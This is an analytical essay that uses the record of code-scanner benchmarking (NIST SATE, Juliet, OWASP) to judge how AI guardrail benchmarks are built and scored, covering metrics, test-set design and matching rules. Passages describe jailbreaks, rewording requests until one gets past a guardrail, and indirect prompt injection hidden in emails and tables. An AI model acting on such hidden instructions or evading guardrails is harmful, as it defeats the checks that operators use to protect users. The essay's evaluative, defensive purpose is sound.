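# What the record of code security scanner comparisons predicts about benchmarking AI guardrails

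## Code scanners, AI guardrails and how each is compared

A code scanner is a program that searches other software for security flaws. An AI guardrail is a filter that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks what a policy forbids. In both markets, many vendors promise to catch the same things, every product makes mistakes, and buyers can hardly tell which makes the fewest. Researchers, governments and vendors have compared scanners since the early 2000s. Guardrail comparisons are only a few years old, and they look much like the early scanner studies. The scanner record may therefore help predict how guardrail comparisons will turn out, if the two kinds of tool are alike in the ways that matter.

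### How a scanner finds a flaw

Many websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with commands in a language called SQL. If a site handles its visitors' text carelessly, a visitor can smuggle in commands of their own. This flaw is SQL injection, and MITRE's *CWE-89* gives a small example of it. (MITRE is a US non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public catalogue of types of software flaw. SQL injection is number 89.) A page lets a logged-in user search their own items by name, and the program builds the database command by joining the typed text onto a fixed string. If the user wiley types "lamp", the command asks for rows that meet this condition:

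`owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'lamp'`

Now suppose wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` instead. The quotation mark after "name" closes the item name early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command:

`owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

Databases evaluate AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so every row meets the condition and the page displays everybody's items. The standard fix is a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the text can never be run as instructions.

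Static application security testing (SAST) looks for such flaws in source code without running it. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021), in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, published by the US standards institute NIST, liken a static scanner to a human code reviewer. On the search page, a SAST tool would treat text from the search box as untrusted. It would follow that text into the variable that holds the command, then to the line that sends the command to the database, and check whether any step makes the text safe. No step does, so the tool would report a warning with a line number and, usually, a CWE number. According to Black and colleagues, the simplest static tools only search for functions that programmers should no longer use, while the most advanced can verify that code faithfully implements a communication protocol.

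Dynamic application security testing (DAST) probes a running application from outside, much as an attacker would. A DAST tool finds the search box, submits text like wiley's and compares the response with that of an ordinary search. A page full of other people's items, or a database error message, reveals the flaw. Dynamic testing produces few false alarms, if any, according to Black and colleagues, and NIST advises developers to run such a tool on any software with a network interface. However, the tool can test only the pages it reaches, and it cannot identify the faulty line of code.

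Interactive application security testing (IAST) watches an application from inside while it runs. Monitoring code in the search page would record that text from the browser reached the database command unaltered. The developer gets evidence from a real run and the location of the flaw in the code, but only for the parts of the program that somebody uses during the test.

None of these methods is reliable, and for static tools there is a mathematical reason. Delaitre, Stivalet and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Bug Finders* that static analysis is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether it contains a given flaw. Tools therefore have to approximate. Some flag uncertain cases and raise false alarms on sound code, while others leave them unflagged and miss real flaws. Static tools also find fewer flaws in more complicated code. In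 the same study, they found about 20% of the flaws in the simplest artificial test programs, and about 16% when the flaw was inside a common structure such as an "if" statement or a loop.

### How a guardrail screens a conversation

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot how many ibuprofen tablets an adult can safely take in a day. An input filter classifies the question as safe and passes it to the language model behind the chatbot, which drafts an answer. An output filter checks the draft, finds nothing the pharmacy's policy forbids, and releases it. The customer notices at most a short delay. If the customer had asked for a stranger's home address, the input filter would have blocked the request before it reached the language model.

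Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI products, explains in its comparison *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* why some operators use both an input filter and an output filter. The input filter is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model out of its restrictions, and blocking them early saves the cost of running the main model. The output filter catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Other products screen only the input or only the output, and a single filter can sometimes score the request and the answer together.

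A guardrail can be as crude as a list of banned words, but recent comparisons mostly cover guard models, which are trained language models or classifiers used as guardrails. Typically, the software inserts the customer's message into a template, often with the operator's safety policy (the written rules for which content to flag). The guard model then calculates a score, which is the probability that the right label is "unsafe", and the software compares it with a threshold. If the ibuprofen question scores 0.12 and the threshold is 0.5, the verdict is "safe", but with a threshold of 0.1 the same model would have blocked the question. Many guard models return only a word, not a score, so whoever trained the model has in effect chosen the threshold.

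An evaluator who wants to compare several guard models has to convert their answers to one format, which takes judgment. The models that Artificial Analysis tested answered in structured data, with "harmful" or "unharmful", or with yes or no, and the firm converted everything to safe or unsafe. Some of the models also take a policy as input at the time of use, so the firm wrote one. The policy treats a question about building a pipe bomb as a violation, but allows a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history and a request for a steamy romance scene between adults. A homework site for children would presumably need a policy that prohibits the romance scene.

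The way researchers convert a guard model's labels into "safe" or "unsafe" can decide the result. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) compared 14 guard models, including Alibaba's Qwen Guard, which has a third label, "controversial". They counted "controversial" as unsafe, and Qwen Guard came first, catching 84% of the unsafe items. If they had counted it as safe, the same model would have caught 47% and come tenth.

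### Four outcomes and three measures

To score a scanner or a guardrail, an evaluator needs ground truth, the list of correct answers for the test items. Each verdict is then one of four types. A true positive is a real flaw or harmful item that the tool flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is sound code or a harmless item that the tool flags, and a true negative is one that it does not flag.

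Three measures follow from these counts. Recall is the share of flaws or harmful items that the tool flags (true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives). Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct (true positives divided by all flags). The false positive rate is the share of sound or harmless items that the tool flags (false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives).

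The table applies them to an invented test of 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It compares a plausible guardrail with three worthless tools that OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, uses to explain how it scores its own scanner test.

| Tool | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
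| Plausible guardrail | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The tool that flags everything is the best one here on recall, and the tool that does nothing is the best on false positive rate, so a comparison needs at least two numbers. The reader also has to know what was in the test, because precision in particular depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are truly flawed or harmful. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat, a public dataset that Artificial Analysis used, are toxic, while 55% of the items in the collection that Harsh and colleagues put together are unsafe. A guardrail with the plausible tool's recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5% would have a precision of about 55% at the first prevalence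 and about 95% at the second.

People still want a single number, usually the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The plausible guardrail has an F1 of 0.71. Artificial Analysis leads with F1 averaged over three datasets, although it also reports both kinds of error separately. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023), on NIST's most recent large scanner comparison, instead keeps recall and precision separate because tools that make quite different errors can have the same F1. The same is true of guardrails. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, Qwen Guard and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety have almost the same F1, 0.756 and 0.761, but Qwen Guard misses 16% of the unsafe items and Nemotron Safety misses 23%.

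Harsh and colleagues treat recall as the most important measure because they consider a missed harmful item more dangerous than a needless block. Artificial Analysis holds that which error is worse depends on the product, because a clinical tool may have to catch nearly everything, while a social platform can tolerate a few misses and loses users if it keeps blocking harmless messages. The second view is easier to defend. Qwen Guard had the highest recall, but by the published counts it also flagged about 46% of the safe items. Most of those items scored just below the toxicity cut-off, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms, but few operators could accept a rate anywhere near 46%.

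### Comparisons of scanners since 2004, and of guardrails

The earliest scanner comparison considered here is *A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java*, written in 2004 by Rutar, Almazan and Foster at the University of Maryland. It covered five free tools that look for programming errors in general, including security flaws. One of them, Bandera, could not run on any realistic program. The researchers ran the other four on five mid-sized applications, and the number of warnings differed widely between tools. On one 3D-modelling program, ESC/Java issued 12,813 warnings and FindBugs issued 481. No tool was best overall, and even tools that looked for the same kind of bug often reported it in different places. There were far too many warnings for the researchers to check whether each one was correct, so the study is better evidence of disagreement between the tools than of their accuracy.

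NIST began its own series in 2008 with the Static Analysis Tool Exposition, or SATE. NIST's *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008 Workshop* describes how nine teams ran their own tools on open-source C and Java programs and sent in the output, part of which researchers led by NIST then analysed. NIST warned readers not to use the results to rate or choose tools, and has repeated the warning ever since. Buyers seem to have given weight to the exercise anyway, as several toolmakers told NIST that customers had demanded that they take part.

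In 2010 the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software (CAS) ran nine tools itself, in their default configuration, on artificial programs. CAS knew exactly what flaws the programs contained because its staff had put them there. The programs became the Juliet test suite, whose first version had about 60,000 test cases covering 177 types of flaw in the CWE catalogue. Recall and precision differed greatly between tools, and the ranking of the tools changed from one type of flaw to another.

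OWASP released its Benchmark in April 2015, with 20,983 small test cases in Java, each either a real vulnerability or a decoy. A later version, finished in June 2016, cut the number to just under 3,000 and made the collection a working web application, so that DAST and IAST tools could be tested on the same cases as SAST tools. Anyone can download it and compute a score. OWASP says that most of the test cases are considerably simpler than real applications.

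The fifth SATE, with 14 tools, gave some idea of how much that simplicity matters. Delaitre and colleagues found that precision was higher overall on artificial Java programs than on two real applications, and that it also differed between the two applications. The sixth SATE ran from 2018 to 2023 and again found that a tool's success varied a great deal with the test case, the type of flaw and the complexity of the code. Participants had run their tools in 2018 and 2019, so the versions described were about four years old by the time Delaitre and colleagues published the report.

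Guardrail comparisons grew out of public collections of labelled prompts. ToxicChat, from 2023, contains messages that real users sent to a public chatbot. XSTest, from the same year, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that include alarming words. WildGuardTest, from 2024, has about 1,700 items. GuardBench also appeared in 2024. Harsh and colleagues report that Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 models on 40 datasets for it and noted that there was no generally accepted classification of unsafe content. Harsh and colleagues' own study, dated April 2026, used 79,331 items from four public sources.

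Artificial Analysis ran its comparison on 7,232 prompts from ToxicChat, XSTest and WildGuardTest. It worked in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guard models tested, but says it carried out the analysis independently. It calls the comparison exploratory and notes that the field has no common evaluation standard. Both this comparison and the one by Harsh and colleagues scored only prompts, so neither tested how well the same models would work as output filters, which check the chatbot's answers.

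### What the scanner record might predict

Code scanners are a reasonable precedent for AI guardrails. Both are imperfect detectors that trade missed items against false alarms, and each product's maker chooses the balance. Both are commercial products, so a published score is worth money to somebody. Nobody can list every way to write a vulnerable program or phrase a harmful request, so any test of either tool is a sample that somebody has to choose.

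If the precedent holds, four things should be true of guardrails.

1. Guardrails will overlap less than buyers expect. Two products that both advertise detection of hate speech, for example, will often catch different examples of it, as the Java tools of 2004 did with bugs. If guardrails turn out to miss mostly the same items, this prediction is wrong.
2. Rankings will change with the test set and the metric. Some movement is almost certain: in the results of Harsh and colleagues, Google's ShieldGemma has the highest precision of the 14 models and comes eleventh by recall. What needs testing is whether the changes are large enough to alter a sensible buyer's choice.
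3. Scores on public tests will overstate performance on new inputs. The gap that Delaitre and colleagues found between artificial and real programs points this way, but it is weak support, because simpler test code could explain it even if no vendor had ever tuned a tool to a test.
4. Vendors will dispute results, sometimes rightly. That they will complain is a safe bet. The interesting part is how often they turn out to have a case, as they arguably did in 2015, when OWASP withdrew some of its test cases after toolmakers challenged the official answers.

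Three differences between guardrails and scanners could undermine the inference. First, a guardrail enforces a policy, so a verdict that is correct for one operator can be wrong for another, whereas wiley's search page leaks other people's items whatever its owner prefers. Second, a guardrail blocks a message automatically, while a scanner's warning normally has no effect until a developer looks at it. Third, people can reword a blocked request until a version gets past the guardrail, but source code does not adapt to evade a scanner.

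## Building the test set

*Evaluating Bug Finders* (Delaitre et al.) names three properties that a test set for scanners should have. It should be realistic, meaning close to the software that companies use. It should come with ground truth, so that the evaluator knows where every flaw is. It should also contain enough flaws of each type for statistics, because a tool that happens to miss the only flaw of a given type in a small program will look worse than it is. A collection of large commercial programs with every flaw identified would have all three properties, but none exists, and creating one would take immense resources. Test sets with any two of the three are easy to find.

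Guardrail evaluators face a similar choice, although for common kinds of harm they have a way out that scanner evaluators lack.

### Three compromises for scanners

NIST's fifth SATE, whose full results came out in 2018, used three kinds of test programs, each lacking a different property: production software, software with known CVEs, and synthetic programs.

Production software is realistic, and a large program contains many flaws, but nobody knows where they all are. An evaluator can still estimate precision by checking a sample of each tool's warnings. From the second SATE onwards, NIST's analysts drew 30 warnings at random from each tool's output, with more weight on the severe ones. If 18 of the 30 were correct, the tool's precision on warnings like these would be about 60%. Recall cannot be calculated without the total number of flaws, which is unknown. The tools' combined findings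 do not provide that total, because they omit any flaw that every tool missed.

Publicly reported vulnerabilities (CVEs) identify some of the flaws in real programs. NIST paired an older version of a program that had CVEs with a newer version in which the developers had fixed some or all of them. An evaluator can count how many of the CVEs a tool finds in the older version and check whether it stops warning about those fixed in the newer one. However, a single program rarely has enough CVEs for statistical analysis. Evaluators also can't measure precision, because a warning about any other line may be a false alarm or may point to a real flaw that nobody has reported.

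Synthetic programs provide ground truth and large numbers of test cases, but they are less realistic. NIST used version 1.2 of the Juliet suite, with 61,387 test cases in C and C++ and 25,477 in Java. Experts had written short code templates with planted flaws, and a computer combined them into complete test programs. The same flaw appears in many settings: on its own, inside an "if" statement, inside a loop, or with the data passing through several functions first. Each bad function has a good counterpart that lacks the flaw but is otherwise identical. For SQL injection, the bad function might put a visitor's text into the database command, while the good one sends a harmless fixed text through the same lines. Because the location of every flaw is recorded, a computer can do most of the scoring, although some of Juliet's official answers were wrong and later versions corrected them.

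Delaitre and colleagues explain which measures can be calculated with each type of test set. Coverage here means the range of flaw types a tool can detect, and the discrimination rate is the share of matched pairs in which a tool flags the bad version but not the good one.

| Measure | Production software | Software with CVEs | Synthetic programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Limited | Limited | Yes |
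| Recall | No | Limited | Yes |
| Precision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discrimination rate | No | Limited | Yes |
| Overlap | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the synthetic programs let evaluators calculate every measure, which probably explains much of their popularity. The numbers may not hold for real software.

### Synthetic scores and real flaws

Scores on synthetic cases often do not hold for real vulnerabilities. In NIST's 2018 report on the fifth SATE, recall was mostly higher on synthetic cases than on CVEs. The report also gives applicable recall, which counts only the types of flaw that a tool is meant to detect. In the most striking result, a Java scanner that NIST calls Tool M had an applicable recall of 78% on synthetic cases and 0% on CVEs.

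The 0% should be read with some caution, because CVEs are few and a biased sample. They are flaws that got past the developers' own checks before release, possibly including checks with a scanner. Tool M might do considerably better than 0% for a developer who runs it on new code every day. But the drop in precision from synthetic to real Java programs supports the same conclusion and does not depend on CVEs. Three of the four tools had a precision of about 90% on the synthetic programs.

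Delaitre and colleagues cite a study in which Kupsch and Miller compared scanners with an in-depth manual search for vulnerabilities. Of the flaws the manual search found, the scanners also found simple programming mistakes, but none of the vulnerabilities that required a deep understanding of the code or its design. A synthetic program built from a short template can hardly contain a vulnerability of that kind, because it has almost no design.

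### Injecting flaws into real programs

After the fifth SATE, NIST's researchers announced in *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* that they would change how they produced test cases for the next one, by injecting artificial flaws into real programs. The test cases would be realistic, whoever injected the flaws would know where they were, and there could be as many flaws as the statistics required.

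Others had tried this before. IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, made 7,770 test cases by inserting snippets of flawed code into 16 open-source programs. The snippets were unrelated to what the rest of the program did, so they did not resemble programmers' real mistakes. A later system, LAVA, could insert thousands of flaws in minutes, but it changed the flow of data through the program in a somewhat unrealistic way.

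Delaitre and colleagues' report on the sixth SATE describes stricter requirements for injected flaws. Each flaw had to fit within the program's existing data flow and look like a human programmer's work. Only a narrow range of inputs was supposed to trigger it, because developers would soon notice a flaw that broke the program all the time. The clearest test of the method was Wireshark, a network traffic analyser. NIST found 49 real vulnerabilities in Wireshark's bug tracker and injected 26 more, using a purpose-built tool to find suitable places. Almost every flaw came with an input that triggered it, to prove it was real.

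Eleven scanners analysed the C code of Wireshark. Three found none of the 75 flaws, and the table shows the other eight.

| Tool | Recall on 49 existing flaws | Recall on 26 injected flaws |
|---|---|---|
| C | 18% | 31% |
| B | 16% | 19% |
| K | 10% | 12% |
| D | 10% | 31% |
| E | 6% | 35% |
| H | 6% | 35% |
| F | 2% | 42% |
| G | 0% | 31% |

On average, these eight tools found 9% of the existing flaws and 29% of the injected ones, and every tool did better on the injected flaws. The order of the tools changed too. Tool F did best on injected flaws, finding 11 of 26, but found only one of the 49 existing flaws. Tool B came second on existing flaws and second to last on injected ones. Some of this reshuffling may be chance, since Tool B would have matched Tool C on injected flaws if it had found three more, but chance is unlikely to explain Tool F's results.

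Delaitre and colleagues' main explanation is that the injected flaws were simpler on average. Among the 16 simplest flaws in Wireshark, the eight tools found between 25% and 69%. Among the 12 most complex, one tool found one flaw and the others found nothing. But nine of the injected flaws were in that most complex group. NIST had made them by adding a huge offset to a valid memory address, and a static tool has almost no way to recognise the result as invalid. Without those nine, average recall on the injected flaws rises to about 45%. So some injected flaws were nearly impossible to find, and most of the others were easier to find than real flaws.

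More automation produced a worse test set. For the database program SQLite, NIST used an automated injector from the company GrammaTech to create 30 flaws, but 26 of them depended on a variable that no attacker could control. NIST concluded that the SQLite results were unlikely to show how well the tools work on real software. It advises buyers to try tools on their own code before adopting them. This is sensible, although, as is usual with real code, nobody knows where all the flaws are.

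### Live traffic, known attacks and written prompts

Guardrail test sets involve the same compromises. Sampled live traffic corresponds to production software, documented incidents correspond to CVEs, and prompts that researchers write or generate correspond to Juliet.

Live traffic is the most realistic test data, and a busy service has more of it than an evaluator can use. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for AI agents, reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. An operator can check the first figure by reviewing blocked messages. The second is much harder to check, because someone has to find the harmful messages among those the guardrail allowed.

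Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and a guardrail has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of a million messages, it would pass about 949,000, of which 200 would be harmful. A reviewer reading passed messages at random would have to read about 237,000 to find 50 of those misses. If the guardrail missed only 2% of harmful messages, there would be just 20 misses to find. The reviewer could save time by reading only messages that scored just below the threshold, but would then overlook harmful messages that the guardrail scored as clearly safe.

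Test data is easier to label for guardrails than for scanners. A person can usually read and label a chat message in under a minute, whereas nobody can certify that a large program has no further flaws. When a harm is common, labelling a random sample of real traffic is therefore practical. About 7% of ToxicChat's messages are toxic, so 5,000 of them contain roughly 350 toxic ones. No scanner test set has combined real-world data, ground truth and a reasonable number of cases. However, people may disagree about the labels, and for rare harms, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, any random sample small enough to label might contain no examples.

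One alternative is to collect traffic around threats the operator already knows about. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail tested this way, with a separate set of production messages for each of six new threats. Where production supplied too few harmless messages, the company's defensive security team added some. The developers also tested the guardrail on independent reproductions of the attacks, to check that the improvements were not limited to their own traffic. They used six public benchmarks as well. This seems a good design for an operator, but the test set cannot include threats that nobody has noticed, and outsiders normally cannot repeat a test on a company's private traffic.

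Among these guardrail tests, *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) comes closest to using a set of CVEs. Part of its test set is jailbreak prompts verified to have bypassed the safety measures of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Like CVEs, these attacks are real and fairly certain to be harmful. They are also a selected sample, because each had already defeated a leading model, and guardrail makers may have trained on any that are public. Unlike a CVE, a jailbreak does not come with a repaired version that a guardrail should let through.

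Written and generated prompts are the most convenient option. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) used a small, handwritten set to test a simple pattern-based guardrail, which had a precision of 73% and a recall of 69%. It warns against treating these as rates for production traffic, since the examples were deliberately adversarial. *Poly-Guard* (2025) is much larger, with more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, all derived from real safety policies. It criticises earlier sets because their harmful prompts often state their purpose openly and their harmless ones are too easy. If that is right, a high score on those sets is weak evidence that a guardrail can handle harder prompts, just as finding a flaw in a ten-line program is weak evidence that a scanner can handle a large codebase.

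### What goes into a pooled suite

Many of the larger suites pool datasets of several types, so they don't fit under just one of the three compromises. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) pooled 40 datasets at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, five of these were new, and the suite tests guardrails in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. GuardBench is large and varied, but its realism and the accuracy of its labels depend on the datasets it includes, and *Poly-Guard* fairly objects that it inherits their limitations.

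A large test set can also draw most of its items from a few sources. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduced GuardZoo, a suite of 32,460 items from nine datasets. Half of the items come from Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and another 15% come from ToxicChat. Harsh and colleagues pooled HarmBench, StrongREJECT, RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails. HarmBench has only 400 prompts in the version that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) lists. At that size, it makes up at most half a percent of their pool, so a guardrail could fail on every HarmBench prompt with hardly any effect on its overall score.

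Averaging over datasets has the opposite effect. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight in its main score, so XSTest's 450 prompts count for a third of the result even though they are about 6% of the items. This favors guardrails that do well on XSTest. The weighting may still be reasonable, because XSTest measures whether guardrails overreact to alarming words, and that matters to users.

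Pooling datasets also causes trouble with categories. Scanner evaluators have the CWE catalogue, though they sometimes have to group its entries. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that guardrail datasets often define their safety categories in incompatible ways, which makes comparisons by category unreliable. Its evaluation therefore uses only the labels safe and unsafe. GuardZoo's developers instead relabelled everything under one scheme of 15 categories, with several language models checking the labels and humans settling disputes. This takes more work but lets an evaluator report which kinds of harm a guardrail misses, which a buyer with a particular product in mind needs to know.

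### Harmful and harmless items from different sources

A test set can have a more serious fault when all the harmful items come from one source and all the harmless ones from another. The two groups may then differ in length, format or tone, and a filter can separate them by those differences without detecting harm.

Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the makers of Firefox, built a test set like this for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* to measure how well guardrails detect indirect prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a document that an AI system will read. It took 11,250 emails and 22,550 tables from BIPIA, a dataset of attacks hidden in realistic material. Because this data contained only attacks, Mozilla.ai added the same 11,248 harmless prompts to both the email test and the table test. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, a collection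 of chatbot prompts and responses.

The table shows five of the ten guardrails. The last column follows from the published precision and recall and the sizes of the datasets.

| Guardrail | Recall, emails | Recall, tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 77% | about 32% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
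| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

In the email test, every email contains an attack and none of the harmless items is an email, so a worthless filter that flagged every email and nothing else would get a perfect score. No guardrail in the table behaved quite like that, but the test cannot show whether PIGuard, which Mozilla.ai singled out for praise, recognises attacks in emails or tends to flag emails in general. PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless chatbot prompts, but its false alarm rate on ordinary emails could be much higher or much lower. An operator who wants to screen incoming email would need to know that rate first.

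Sentinel's recall fell from 82% to 2% when the attacks moved from emails to tables. A researcher who had tested only emails would have ranked it near the top and missed this weakness. Deepset's precision rose from 64% on emails to 78% on tables, but only because the table test had twice as many attacks. It caught every attack in both tests and flagged about the same share of harmless prompts.

The problem extends beyond Mozilla.ai. *When Benchmarks Lie* lists 18 datasets of prompts, many of them entirely malicious, such as AdvBench (520 items), or entirely harmless, such as SoftAge (1,000 items). A classifier trained on a pool of such datasets can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, and will then do well on further items from the same datasets. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* also took its harmful and harmless items from different sources, but some of its harmless prompts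 come from a benchmark of requests that only look harmful. This is a partial safeguard, because a filter that relied on alarming words would do badly on those prompts.

Juliet's matched functions largely avoid this fault. The good function differs from the bad one only in the flaw, so a scanner that reacts to the style of the code will flag both or neither. But the matching has to be careful, as NIST found in the sixth SATE. It created SQL injection flaws in Sakai, a learning management system, by replacing parameterized queries with commands that joined the user's text onto a string. The sound versions called `prepareStatement` and the flawed ones called `createStatement`, so a tool could tell them apart by the function name without checking whether the text was dangerous. Delaitre and colleagues suspect that this helped produce the high discrimination rates on Sakai, and say that the sound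 versions should also have used `createStatement`, with properly filtered text.

Among guardrail test sets, XSTest comes closest to matched code. It has ten types of safe prompt, and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes its unsafe prompts as contrasting with them. For example, a safe prompt might ask how to kill the weeds in a garden, and an unsafe one how to kill a neighbour. *Poly-Guard* applies a similar idea on a larger scale, using a language model to remove the harmful part of a prompt and produce a "hard safe" example. The rewritten prompts could have a recognisable style, which would bring back the Sakai problem, so an evaluator should check whether a simple classifier can detect them.

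Harmless counterparts are easiest to make for prompt injection. BIPIA's attacks are instructions embedded in emails and tables, so removing the instructions would leave a harmless version of each. With those, Mozilla.ai's test would have been about as well matched as Juliet. Requests for forbidden content are harder to pair. Changing "neighbour" to "weeds" changes the topic as well as the harm, and for many requests, such as the romance scene between adults, the operator's policy determines whether the original was harmful.

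## Deciding what counts as a correct detection

Comparing the tools' output with the correct answers was much harder for scanners than NIST had expected. For the first SATE, in 2008, NIST planned to compile a master list of security flaws in six programs and mark every warning true or false against it. The tools produced 47,925 warnings, and the analysts reviewed only about 12% of them. They disagreed about when a warning was true and often could not tell where one flaw ended and the next began. NIST gave up on the list and later withdrew its true and false verdicts as well (Okun, Gaucher and Black, 2009, *Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE) 2008*).

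Some of the apparent disagreement between scanners therefore came from how flaws were counted. Guardrail evaluators can mostly avoid that problem, but deciding whether a flag is correct is at least as hard for them as it is for scanner evaluators.

### One bug or 20

Steve Christey of MITRE, one of the analysts, gives an example in the same NIST volume. A function copies text into a 512-byte space in memory without checking that the text fits. Longer text overwrites whatever lies next to that space, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The program calls the function twice, both times with text from outside the program. One scanner might report a single flaw, at the line that copies the text. Another might report two, one for each input. The second scanner would then have twice as many detections for the same problem.

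The gap can be much wider. In a mailing-list post about the exercise, Christey (2008) describes a library function that 20 risky paths lead to, and asks whether that is one bug or 20. The answer also affects precision. Suppose two scanners find the same ten real flaws and both wrongly flag a harmless function with 20 callers. The scanner that reports the function once has a precision of 10 out of 11, or 91%, while the one that reports every caller has a precision of 10 out of 30, or 33%.

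Black argues in *Problems Counting Weaknesses from Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE)* that "one weakness" has no well-defined meaning in most production code. His main example comes from Nagios, a network monitoring program. Nagios releases a piece of memory in two places, and two later lines looked as if they might use the memory after its release. That makes four paths from a release to a use, and one tool issued four warnings. The warnings were wrong, but even if they had been right, the number of flaws would be hard to determine. Four seems too many because the paths share their ends, but one seems too few.

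Black tentatively suggests counting the places where the problem starts and the places where it shows up, then taking the smaller number. The reasoning is that developers rarely need more fixes than that. Under this rule, Nagios has two flaws and Christey's function, where a single length check would repair everything, has one.

However, the rule does not help when tools report the same flaw under different names. In another of Christey's examples, a program multiplies an image's height by its width to calculate how much memory it needs. If an attacker supplies huge values, the result is too large for the computer to store and wraps round to a small number. The program then reserves too little memory and overflows it. One tool might report the faulty multiplication and another the memory overflow, under different CWE numbers. Christey finds one, two or five flaws in the example's seven lines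 of code, depending on how they are counted.

Okun and colleagues estimate that only an eighth to a third of all flaws are simple, meaning that each belongs to one CWE type and involves one or two lines of code. An evaluator needs a rule for counting the rest, and the choice of rule is partly arbitrary.

### Matching warnings

To measure overlap, an evaluator has to decide when two tools have reported the same flaw. NIST's analysts rechecked 30 randomly chosen warnings from their 2008 analysis and found 13 that they should have grouped with other warnings. The original analysis had therefore made the tools look more different than they were.

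NIST wrote much more detailed rules for the third SATE. *Report on the Third Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE 2010)* (Okun, Delaitre and Black, 2011) distinguishes three degrees of association. The table applies them to the search page from MITRE's example of SQL injection.

| Degree | Rule | Two warnings about the search page |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Similar names, and the same start, end and variables | Both tools trace text from the search box to the same database call |
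| Strongly related | Similar paths with the same start or end | One tool traces the whole path, and the other reports only the database call, with no doubt about the variable |
| Weakly related | Different parts of a chain, or paths with something important in common | One tool traces the search box and the other a "sort by" field, and both paths end at the same database call |

An evaluator who counts only equivalent warnings will find less overlap than one who counts all three kinds, even if the tool output is identical. Both choices are valid, for different purposes. A developer who would fix the database call once may want to count all the warnings in the table as one finding, while someone studying how the tools trace data would count them separately.

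Known vulnerabilities also need matching rules, because the line that fails may be far from the line that needs repair. In one Wireshark flaw, a list of protocol versions lacked its last entry, and the program failed elsewhere in the code when it looked up that entry. For such flaws, NIST recorded where the developers had fixed the code, where the failure happened, and any important steps in between. It then searched the tools' output for warnings related to any of these places.

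Tools produced far too many warnings on the synthetic Juliet programs for people to match by hand. For the fifth SATE, NIST put related CWE numbers into groups, so that a tool could get credit for a warning whose number differed slightly from the official one. When someone at Intel asked how the matching worked, Black (2021), in *Tools used to compare static analysis results*, answered that it relied on heuristics and approximate matches. NIST was moving to SARIF, a common format for scanner results, partly to make matching easier. A tool can get credit for a warning about something else if the groups are broad, or be penalised for its choice of name if they are narrow.

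Guardrail tests avoid most of this when they use single prompts, because each prompt gets one verdict. Long conversations are harder to score. If a harmful request builds up over ten messages and the guardrail blocks the eighth, the evaluator has to decide whether that was in time. Categories can also complicate scoring. A guardrail might flag a threat of violence but label it harassment, which is correct if only the "unsafe" verdict matters, but not if the operator sends the two categories to different teams.

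### Five ratings instead of two

People who agree on which flaw a warning refers to may still disagree about whether the warning is correct. In 2008 the analysts came across warnings about overflows that could happen only if an administrator typed an overlong command. Some marked these warnings true because the overflows were real, while others marked them false because an administrator already controls the machine and gains nothing by attacking it.

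NIST tightened its definitions during the analysis but had no time to redo the earlier verdicts. It replaced "true" with "confirmed" and labeled every other warning it had reviewed "unconfirmed", so that nobody would calculate error rates from them. The second SATE used four ratings, and the third used five. The table lists those five and shows how often NIST gave each one to the C warnings it sampled in the fifth SATE.

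| Rating | Meaning | Share of C warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A real flaw that the program can reach and that matters for security | 8% |
| Quality | Poor code that needs a developer's attention, but may be unreachable or irrelevant to security | 24% |
| Insignificant | A true statement about the code that does not matter | 35% |
| False | A wrong conclusion about the code | 30% |
| Unknown | The analysts could not decide | 3% |

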